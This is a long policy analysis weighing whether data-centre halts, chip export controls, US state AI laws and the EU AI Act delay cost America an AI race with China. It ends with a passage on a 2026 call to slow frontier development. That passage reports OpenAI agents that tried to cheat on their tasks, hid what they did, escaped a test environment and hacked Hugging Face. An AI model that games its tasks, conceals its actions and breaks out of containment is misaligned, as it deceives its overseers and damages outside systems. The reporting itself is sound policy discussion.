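Even that overstates the effect on frontier models, because much new capacity serves customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, $5 billion of it on research and $2 billion on running its products. Only a small part of the research money paid for the final training of released models. OpenAI has far more users now, and many data centres do ordinary work such as storing files and running websites. If two thirds of a new gigawatt went to AI and half of that to research, blocking it would deprive researchers of a third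 of a gigawatt.

If Ding is right that countries gain most by spreading a technology widely, the capacity that serves hospitals, factories and offices may matter more than the capacity that trains the next model. Halts would then do real harm if they made AI scarce or expensive, which would happen only if businesses wanted more AI than existing data centres could supply.

The risk grows if halts spread to the places with the most land, gas and power lines. Texas may overtake northern Virginia as the largest market by 2030, according to a forecast in the Associated Press's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), and both have paused some approvals. If Texas, Virginia and Georgia halted approvals for several years, a shortage of sites could become the main limit, and claim 3, that domestic rules would lose the US its lead, would be much stronger, though China would still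 need chips to take advantage of the delay.

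## Selling AI chips to China

China would need enough chips to catch up during an American delay, and Washington has some control over how many it gets. The US government has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022 but has approved some since 2025. Supporters and opponents of these sales both say that their policy would win the race. In one week of December 2025, the White House AI adviser, David Sacks, warned that state AI laws could let China "race ahead", while the administration cleared a powerful Nvidia chip for sale to Chinese companies. BusinessWorld's *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (2025), an opinion column, called China a "useful bogeyman" that Washington forgets when technology companies want to sell there.

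### Four years of changing rules

The first US controls, in October 2022, limited the computing power of the chips that companies could sell to China and the speed at which those chips exchanged data. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was as powerful as its H100 for AI work but exchanged data more slowly. In November 2023, the government restricted chips like the H800 too, under rules summarised in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. It also began to require licences for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about a seventh of the H100's computing power but faster memory, so it is better at running models than at training them.

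In January 2025, days before Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports worldwide. It divided countries into three tiers (Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update*): close allies would have needed no licence, most other countries would usually have received one, and China would usually have been refused. Trump's officials announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce the rule. Sacks said overly strict limits could help rivals catch up if America missed the chance to set the global standard (TechSpot's *US tech czar warns China is only two years behind*).

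Dropping the rule seems to have opened a loophole. Feith, a former National Security Council official, explains that Biden's administration had made the restriction on Chinese subsidiaries part of that rule. For months after it was dropped, subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia could apparently buy servers full of Blackwells, a newer and much faster generation of Nvidia chips. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department said that the 2023 restriction still applied (Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026)).

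Trump's policy on direct sales to China changed several times. He blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, after lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In August the government made the sales conditional on receiving 15% of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), the remark so angered Chinese officials that they told developers not to buy the H20, and China's internet regulator later banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether.

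In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power. A rule issued in January (Federal Register, 2026) lets the Commerce Department judge each application separately. Exporters must show, among other things, that production for China will not take factory capacity away from American customers. The chips must also pass through the United States for testing, and the government charges a 25% tariff on them there.

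The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but in July a Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

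### What the rules allow now

The day before Kress spoke, and three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the government issued a rule on Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) links the rule to reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling. Unusually for a regulator, the department's export bureau, BIS (2026), announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Kessler, who runs the bureau, had recently pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

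| Transaction | American rule, early December 2026 | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips to China | Licence required; Trump says none will go | Some arrive through smugglers |
| H200 chips to China | Decided case by case | Nvidia has stopped shipping, and Beijing limits imports |
| Advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad | Licence required | Some apparently bought without one before May 2026 |
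| Advanced chips for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Licence required since 19 November | Existing centres have until mid-February 2027 to get one |
| Advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil | Licence required since 19 November, with an exemption for American-owned buyers | Too recent to judge |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit on rented computing in the government's unit of chip performance. This is equivalent to only about 760 H100s, or 1% of the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. The rule also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule. Companies can comment until 19 January, so the details may change. China promised "necessary measures" in response, according to Stan's *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (2026).

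### The case for withholding chips

Anthropic thinks that only a shortage of compute holds China's developers back. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, accepts that China will eventually make its own advanced chips whatever America does. But in September 2025 he expected AI to become transformative within about three years, so he thought export controls would be worthwhile even if they worked only until then. He told the Senate that America should also refuse to sell China the H200 (Chhabra).

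Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much AI computing capacity as America in 2026. He expects chip sales to China to hurt American companies in foreign markets too, because Chinese companies would use the chips to train better models and build cloud services for export. He rejects the claim that export controls drive China to build its own chip industry, pointing out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls.

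Allen likewise argues that sales would not reduce China's effort to become independent, using nuclear submarines as a hypothetical example. If America offered to sell them, China would buy them, copy them and keep paying its own shipyards to build more. But copying is a smaller danger with chips, because a copied design is of little use without the machines to make the chips.

Withholding technology also invites retaliation. In 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by a blacklisted firm, then shelved the rule when China threatened to respond. That October, China announced broad export controls on rare earths, which American manufacturers need.

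Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in denying them chips. It also trains on Amazon's chips, which makes it less dependent on Nvidia's success. But it refuses to serve majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, which has presumably cost it some revenue.

### The case for selling them

In July 2025, Sacks said that America's best chips should stay out of China, but he was willing to allow sales of the H20, which he called a "deprecated chip" (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). He did not want to "hand Huawei the entire Chinese market" when Nvidia could win much of it with an inferior product (Wccftech, *NVIDIA H20 AI chip ban was lifted to counter Huawei*). Designing a new chip is expensive however few are sold, so a guaranteed home market would help Huawei pay for better chips and compete abroad.

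Huang was more concerned about developers. He told Fortune (2025) that about half of the world's AI researchers are in China and that it is a mistake not to have them build on American technology. Models tend to run best on the chips their developers wrote software for, and many foreign users download Chinese models. If Chinese developers write for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, some of those users may eventually buy from Huawei. Huang also argued that China could train frontier models anyway by linking large numbers of weaker chips (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang nearly lost his composure*).

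The two arguments for sales are hard to combine. If Huawei's chips are good enough to make American controls pointless, they are probably good enough for China to stop depending on Nvidia. Opponents of sales also have a difficulty, because if Huawei is as far behind as Feith thinks, Chinese companies would have to rely on Nvidia for years, which is what Sacks wanted.

Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in selling chips to China. Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero by October 2025. The US government now has a financial interest too. A 25% tariff on the full price of the chips Nvidia sold to China last quarter would raise $600 million. Trump's stake in Nvidia had reached as much as $62 million before Huang resigned in November, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

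### Beijing's refusal to buy

Beijing's response to the H200 is the best available test of the dependence argument, and it counts against the argument. China began approving imports case by case in August, but required companies to keep most of their chips outside the mainland. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that domestic chips had already taken over the Chinese market, and that Washington had allowed each buyer up to about 100,000 H200s. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Lutnick's remark may have hardened Beijing's position, but China had been trying to reduce its dependence for years. According to Allen, the Chinese memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people to replacing American technology in 2019, before any significant American controls applied to it.

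China's dependence on U.S. chips may not last. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* argues that developers can switch to other chips over time. Google and Anthropic have already trained models on non-Nvidia chips for commercial reasons, without a government ordering them to.

Chinese companies may still be short of chips despite Beijing's refusal. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because $2.4 billion would buy only about 96,000 chips at $25,000 each. But even a much smaller stockpile would suggest that the companies want chips their government won't let them have. Feith thinks some officials may be holding out for Blackwells, or may know that companies can get better chips by smuggling or renting them.

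### Shortages, smuggling and Huawei's growth

Chinese developers' complaints support the case for denying China advanced chips. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results, because they had H800s instead of H100s. A Tencent executive said in 2025 that tighter controls would widen the gap with America in the short term. These statements are more credible than American ones because the speakers gain little by admitting a weakness, although they may have wanted more help from Beijing.

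Smuggling makes the controls less effective. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, was about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted chips to China through Malaysia. Smuggling is also evidence that China is short of chips, since buyers would not take such risks for chips they could easily replace.

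Huawei's history suggests that controls on manufacturing can do more damage than controls on finished chips. In 2019 it released an AI chip made with a 7-nanometre process, a year before Nvidia sold one. The first Trump administration then cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made the chip. China's best chipmaker, SMIC, has been stuck at 7 nanometres for years because it cannot buy EUV machines. Huawei now makes far more AI chips than it did in 2019, but the manufacturing technology it uses, once ahead of Nvidia's, is years behind.

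Allen finds that the threat of being cut off made Chinese leaders and companies much more determined to replace American technology, and that the controls have both helped and hindered Chinese firms. China's chip output is therefore weak evidence for either side of the debate over controls. It might have grown faster if China had been able to buy EUV machines, or more slowly if China had never feared being cut off.

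### What would have happened without controls

Critics of export controls often point to the quality of Chinese models. *Great Power Antinomies* argues that the controls failed whether DeepSeek built its successful 2025 model without American chips or with chips it got illegally. But controls can slow a country down without stopping it, and DeepSeek might have done better with more chips.

Chhabra rightly asks where China would be without the controls. Suppose the best Chinese models are four months behind. The controls have gained America four months if China would otherwise have drawn level, but nothing if Chinese companies always trail by about that much because they learn from each American release. The gap today would be the same in either case, and researchers have no China without controls to use as a comparison. They cannot easily compare the years before and after 2022 either, because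 American spending on AI and Chinese engineering both changed enormously in that time.

If 660,000 H100 equivalents were a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, the total was about 2 million. Releasing 600,000 H200s, which have the same computing power as H100s, would raise it by 30%. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Parrack's estimate implies, Chinese research would become about 14% faster and gain less than two months in a year. This rough estimate is probably too high, because China has added chips since the end of 2025 and companies would use many of the H200s to serve customers. The amount of AI those customers could use might grow more, by up to 30%.

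### Which race the chips would help win

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, told Axios in *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) that in the AI race "the metric is market share". By that measure, every Nvidia chip in a Chinese data centre helps America, but if the goal is for America to reach AGI first, the same chip helps China. Under Chhabra's three-year window, Huawei's strength in 2035 is almost irrelevant, but someone who expects AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, has more reason to worry about losing a huge market to Huawei.

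Even a government that cares only about market share has to decide which market it wants a share of. Feith wants American companies to win customers for chips, cloud services and models worldwide, and thinks that selling chips to China would make this harder. CNAS similarly recommends strict controls on China and more computing power for partners such as India and Brazil. It warns that relying too much on restrictions could push friendly countries towards other suppliers. The November rule creates that risk in Brazil and four South-East Asian countries, although Huawei cannot yet offer them much while its customers in China are short of chips.

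## State AI laws in the United States and the delay of Europe's AI Act

In 2018, according to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. He was testifying about the misuse of Facebook users' data. Opponents of AI regulation have relied on this argument (claim 3) ever since, mostly against state laws, because Congress has passed few AI laws of its own.

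### California's vetoed safety bill

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. The developer of such a model would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, protect it against theft and hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care to prevent a disaster, such as a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage.

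A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. OpenAI argued that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California, and that the federal government should set rules about national security. Anthropic, which had obtained some amendments, thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

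The bill passed the state Assembly 49–15 and cleared the Senate easily, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main objection, which was unrelated to China, was that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, so it might miss a small model that was just as dangerous.

### The ten-year freeze

The freeze that the House passed in May 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing nearly all laws written specifically for AI. States could still have enforced general laws, such as those against fraud. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) notes that the freeze would have replaced the state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

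The House passed the freeze by 215–214 as part of a large tax and spending bill, so the vote is poor evidence of what members thought about AI. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said afterwards that she would have voted against the bill had she known it contained the freeze.

Ted Cruz of Texas led the Senate effort to freeze state AI laws. Arbel and Tokson quote him arguing that America would beat China through innovation, not "European style regulations". They also quote the head of a technology trade group, who called the freeze "important in the race against China". Cruz rewrote the freeze so that states that regulated AI would lose access to a $500 million federal fund, and later offered to shorten it to five years.

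Many opponents of the freeze were Republicans. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop it, and Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of singers' voices. After her compromise with Cruz collapsed, the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the freeze. The idea returned that autumn, according to StateScoop.

The margin overstates opposition to the freeze, because Cruz himself voted to remove it once he had lost. The vote of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, suggests that someone can believe the AI race matters without believing that state laws will make America lose it. He also voted to remove the freeze, although he has warned that if America falls behind China in AI, it will fall behind militarily, economically and scientifically.

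### Trump's order against state laws

That November, House Republican leaders considered adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Trump supported them, repeating his warning about China and demanding "one Federal Standard" in a post quoted in Feedbagel's *Republicans Seek to Revive Federal AI Regulation Preemption in Defense Bill*. A group of lawmakers opposed the ban in a letter to the leaders of both chambers, published by the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025). The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, dropped the plan in early December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both defeats to the lack of a meaningful federal standard to replace the state laws.

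Trump then acted alone, signing an order on 11 December 2025 in which he declared that America was in "a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its AI companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with listed laws could lose some federal grants, including leftover money for broadband. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) said a draft of the order would have "far less teeth than legislation".

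A president cannot repeal a state law, so his lawyers have to persuade a court that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and there are hardly any federal AI statutes. The lawyers can argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden trade between states. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens, even though nearly all the farms were in other states.

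In *China races ahead on AI*, Maginnis (2025) defends the order by comparing it to the light regulation of the internet in the 1990s, which he thinks helped America dominate the digital economy. The closest precedent from that decade is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred new state taxes on internet access for three years. Unlike the order, it was an act of Congress, and it froze a type of tax rather than most state laws about a technology.

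### The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

A year after his veto, Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and issue a report with each new model. They must tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers do not have to pass a test or get permission before releasing a model.

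Governor Hochul persuaded legislators to make New York's RAISE Act more like California's law, and signed it a few days after Trump's order. The act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that also requires independent audits.

Bullock points out that xAI complied with the California law by publishing a very brief framework that describes its precautions in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to make the company provide more. A law that allows this is unlikely to slow companies down, but it may not make their models much safer.

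### The 2026 bills in Congress

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about how people use AI. In exchange, it would have imposed federal safety duties on large developers, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In the statements the article quotes, both sponsors spoke of American leadership but did not mention China.

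Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI. It would have let a federal agency license auditors and set minimum standards for safety reports, which would have addressed the problem of xAI's brief framework. But he opposed passing it as written because he expected courts to extend its ban on state laws beyond the three frontier laws. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the minimum standards in state laws into a federal maximum.

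Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers related to catastrophic risks from frontier models, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The federal government could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk and fine a developer that disobeyed up to $10 million per violation per day. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, preferred the bill to a "fifty-state patchwork". Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

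LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to committee on 23 July. The bill will lapse in early January unless the outgoing Congress passes it. Democrats won both chambers in November and plan many AI bills of their own, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think states may still act faster than Congress, since Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments. For now, no federal law overrides the state frontier laws.

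The federal government has meanwhile imposed a much harsher restriction than any of these states. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model because of concerns about its hacking abilities. Bullock explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. The administration had opposed state reporting rules because they might slow American companies, yet it took a leading American model off the market, and the company had no established procedure for contesting the decision. The concern about hacking may have been justified, but the decision is hard to reconcile with a belief that any delay would hand China the lead.

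### Europe's computing sites and delayed rules

Europe is behind both America and China, so its leaders make a different version of the race argument. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a summit in Paris that "the AI race is far from over". She announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for four or five "gigafactories", computing sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By that June, companies and public bodies had submitted 76 expressions of interest in the gigafactories.

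At Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 billion a gigawatt, €20 billion would pay for a little over half a gigawatt in total. The Abilene site in Texas already has more than that. European researchers and companies may well need nearby sites to train and run models, but sites of this size would not put Europe in the lead.

Competitiveness also became a reason to delay parts of the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. The Act bans a few practices, sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and imposes its most detailed rules on "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates.

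| Duties under the AI Act | Original date | Date agreed in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| Rules for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

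Supporters of the delay had a good practical argument. Companies were supposed to follow detailed technical standards that the standards bodies had not finished writing, and some governments had not chosen an authority to enforce the law. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank who had written an influential report on Europe's weak growth, also wanted to pause the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer. The Commission estimated that its whole digital package would save at least €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

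A coalition of 127 civil society groups called the package the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. A job applicant rejected by faulty software in 2027 will have fewer protections than the original law promised. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt until their makers change them significantly, so a longer delay leaves more systems exempt even after it ends. The delay also penalises companies that paid to prepare on time.

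The delay does not apply to the rules for the most capable models, so it can do little to help a European company build one. It could help Europe spread AI through its economy if hospitals and employers were avoiding useful software because they did not know what the law would require. This benefit is more plausible and, under Ding's theory, more valuable. But patients and job applicants also have to trust the software, and weaker protections could make them resist it.

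### What the rules cost

No developer has published what it spends on complying with SB 53, so the cost has to be estimated from what the law requires. Assigning 50 people to the work full time, at $500,000 each including overheads, would cost a developer $25 million a year, or about 0.4% of the $7 billion that OpenAI spent on compute alone in 2024. This estimate is probably high, because the law mostly requires documents and many of these people would be doing safety work anyway.

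Other laws can cost smaller companies proportionally more. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000–330,000 to set up the one the AI Act requires for high-risk products, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. Economists working for the state of California estimated that its 2018 privacy law would initially cost $50,000 for a company with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. Except in the first row, the table compares these estimates with the budgets of hypothetical companies.

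| Rule | Estimated cost | Budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, with 50 staff | $25 million a year | OpenAI's 2024 compute, $7 billion | 0.4% |
| EU quality system, first cost | €330,000 | Revenue of €5 million | 6.6% |
| California privacy law, small company | $50,000 | Revenue of $2 million | 2.5% |
| California privacy law, large company | $2 million | Revenue of $500 million | 0.4% |

Industry estimates for whole economies are much larger. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, calculated that a ten-year freeze on state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, according to S&P Global (2025). The government spends too little on AI for most of this to come from cheaper purchases, so it would have to come mainly from taxes on faster growth. Federal taxes take about 17% of GDP, so for the government to collect an extra $60 billion a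 year, state laws would have to be holding back about $350 billion of GDP. That is almost twice what Furman thinks the entire AI boom, including rising share prices, currently adds.

Time may matter more than money in a race. A company that can easily pay $25 million cannot recover two months lost while a regulator holds up a release. SB 53 has no waiting period, and the final version of RAISE is similar. Claim 3 would be more plausible for a law that made companies wait for a licence, particularly if the regulator had few staff and several models to examine.

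### Whether companies and products left

The Hoover Institution has published the argument that overly restrictive rules could drive talent and investment abroad, possibly to hostile countries. OpenAI predicted an exodus from California if SB 1047 passed. California instead enacted the weaker SB 53, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all remained based there and kept releasing frontier models throughout 2026. This is a fair but imperfect test of the argument, because SB 1047 would have been stricter. Moving would not have helped the companies much, since state laws of this kind generally apply to companies that do business in the state. A developer that moved to Texas would still have to comply unless it gave up its Californian customers.

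European customers have had to wait for some AI products. Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator delayed the EU launch of Google's chatbot Bard until July 2023, two months after it opened to most of the world. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the EU in February 2025, more than 11 weeks after the American launch. Meta withheld some image-processing models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulators. These companies were mostly concerned about privacy and competition law, since few of the AI Act's duties applied yet, but their decisions are still evidence that strict or unclear rules can delay access to AI.

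Italy went further in the spring of 2023, when its privacy regulator forced OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. More people also used tools that hide a user's location, so many Italians seem to have got around the ban quickly.

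It is harder to blame regulation for Europe's shortage of AI companies. Draghi's report found that 40 of the 147 European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to America. They left before the AI Act existed. Draghi blamed a shortage of venture capital and a divided European market as well as regulation, so repealing the Act would probably not bring many of them back.

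### The case for a single national rule

The strongest argument against separate state AI laws is that there are many of them and they differ. In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 measures on AI. Suppose a start-up with revenue of $3 million sells hiring software in ten states that each define AI, discrimination and an adequate audit differently. If complying with each law costs $20,000 in legal advice and paperwork, the start-up spends $200,000, or 6.7% of its revenue. A competitor with revenue of $3 billion might pay the same amount, which is less than 0.01% of its revenue. A single rule that cost $50,000 could protect job applicants just as well and leave the start-up with money to hire another engineer.

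Experience with privacy law supports this argument. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store before and after Europe's privacy law took effect in 2018. About a third of the apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have misused customers' data, but probably not all did. Europe has a single privacy law, so the study is evidence about the burden of strict rules, not of rules that differ from place to place. Different laws in each state would add to that burden.

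Another objection to state AI laws is that they can affect people who did not elect the legislators who passed them. A developer cannot easily train one model for California and another for Ohio, so it may apply the strictest state's rules everywhere. California's legislators could then decide what people in Ohio can use.

Some supporters of preemption think no replacement is necessary. Nathan Leamer, who runs a campaign group allied to the industry, argues in BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* that existing laws on fraud and product liability can handle harms from AI. Those laws work reasonably well when a company can afford to compensate the victims, but they work badly for catastrophes, because a developer that helped cause a deadly epidemic would go bankrupt long before paying for the damage.

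Concern for small companies does not support the preemption that Obernolte and Trahan proposed. The main duties in the California law apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so the law places little burden on start-ups. The laws that do burden start-ups mostly regulate uses of AI such as hiring and health care, which the June draft would have left to the states. Congress could help small companies more by writing one national rule for those uses, but it would have to decide how much protection workers and patients should have, and the parties disagree about that.

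### How rules could protect the lead

A rule can also help the leading country keep its technology to itself. A rival that steals a model's weights gets the results of years of research without having to do the research. If all American developers have to guard their weights properly, none of them can gain an advantage over the others by spending less on security.

SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their models against theft by sophisticated attackers, and large data centres to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. These measures would have made it harder for China to steal American models or train its own on American chips, although opponents said the bill would "let China take the lead". SB 53 is much weaker here. It requires developers to describe how they secure the weights of unreleased models but sets no minimum standard.

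Distillation needs different rules because it uses a model's answers instead of its weights. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could plausibly have, so limits on each account would not stop distillation. Checking customers' identities would help more, though it would also inconvenience honest customers and reduce their privacy.

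Testing before release could also protect the lead, because outsiders cannot distil a model until they have access to it. A two-month testing period would therefore delay Chinese copying by two months. The developer could already use the model for research during that time, so its research lead might even grow.

This argument gained attention after Trump again rejected regulation in September 2026. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi Jinping's position. Two days later, the news site ChinaTechNews published *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026). The article summarises an analysis without naming its author or original publisher, so readers cannot easily check the reasoning. The analysis compares America to a speedboat towing China on water skis, because China depends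 on distillation to make up for its shortage of computing power and would have to slow down if America did.

The comparison is too simple, because Chinese laboratories also make their own advances and could keep working on them while America slowed down. The analysis is a stronger argument for rules that make copying harder than for rules that only slow American research.

### China's binding rules

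When Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, David Sacks said the order had hampered American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". China already had three sets of binding AI rules in force when Biden signed the order in October 2023.

The first of China's rules, issued in 2021, covers algorithms that recommend content. Companies have to register influential algorithms with the government and let users turn off personalized recommendations. Rules on synthetic images, video and voices followed in January 2023. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register the model. By the end of 2024, the internet regulator had registered 302 generative AI services. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

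Official guidance from 2024 for the assessment tells a company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 500 that the model should refuse to answer, and to show that the model refuses at least 95% of those. The model must also refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of acceptable questions, so a company cannot pass by making it refuse everything. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials themselves tested models and that approval could take months.

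Much of this is censorship. The rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and many of the forbidden answers concern politics rather than weapons or cyberattacks. American legislators have no reason to copy these restrictions. The rules also exempt research and products that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a laboratory can train a frontier model without approval. The Chinese government can relax enforcement whenever it thinks the rules are hurting Chinese companies, whereas an American company may have to wait years for a court or a legislature to act.

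Even with those exemptions, a Chinese company needs approval before it can release a new chatbot to the public at home, while an American company under SB 53 only has to publish documents. Repealing SB 53 would therefore remove a much lighter burden than the one Chinese companies already carry. If rules on this scale decided the race, they would be slowing China more than America, but Chinese executives mostly blame their lag on a shortage of chips.

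## The 2026 call to slow AI development and the Trump–Xi meetings

State reporting rules cost frontier developers some money but barely delay them. A deliberate slowdown is meant to delay them, so it is a much harder test of claim 3, that domestic rules or delays cause a country to lose its lead. In September 2026, the heads of several leading American AI companies called for such a slowdown. They use the term "pacing" to mean slowing the rate at which frontier models improve without stopping work on them.

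### From the employees' letter to Amodei's essay

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated development, or recursive self-improvement, means using AI to build the next generation of AI. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) explain that such tools would let a company prove it was keeping its promises, but that the science behind them is at an early stage.

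Events that summer made the request more urgent. A swarm of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Martin explains that the agents were trying to cheat on their assigned tasks and hid what they were doing. Parrack reports that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. In early September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill all humanity by the end of the decade.

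On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published his own proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that safety work was falling behind. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could hijack computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

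He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
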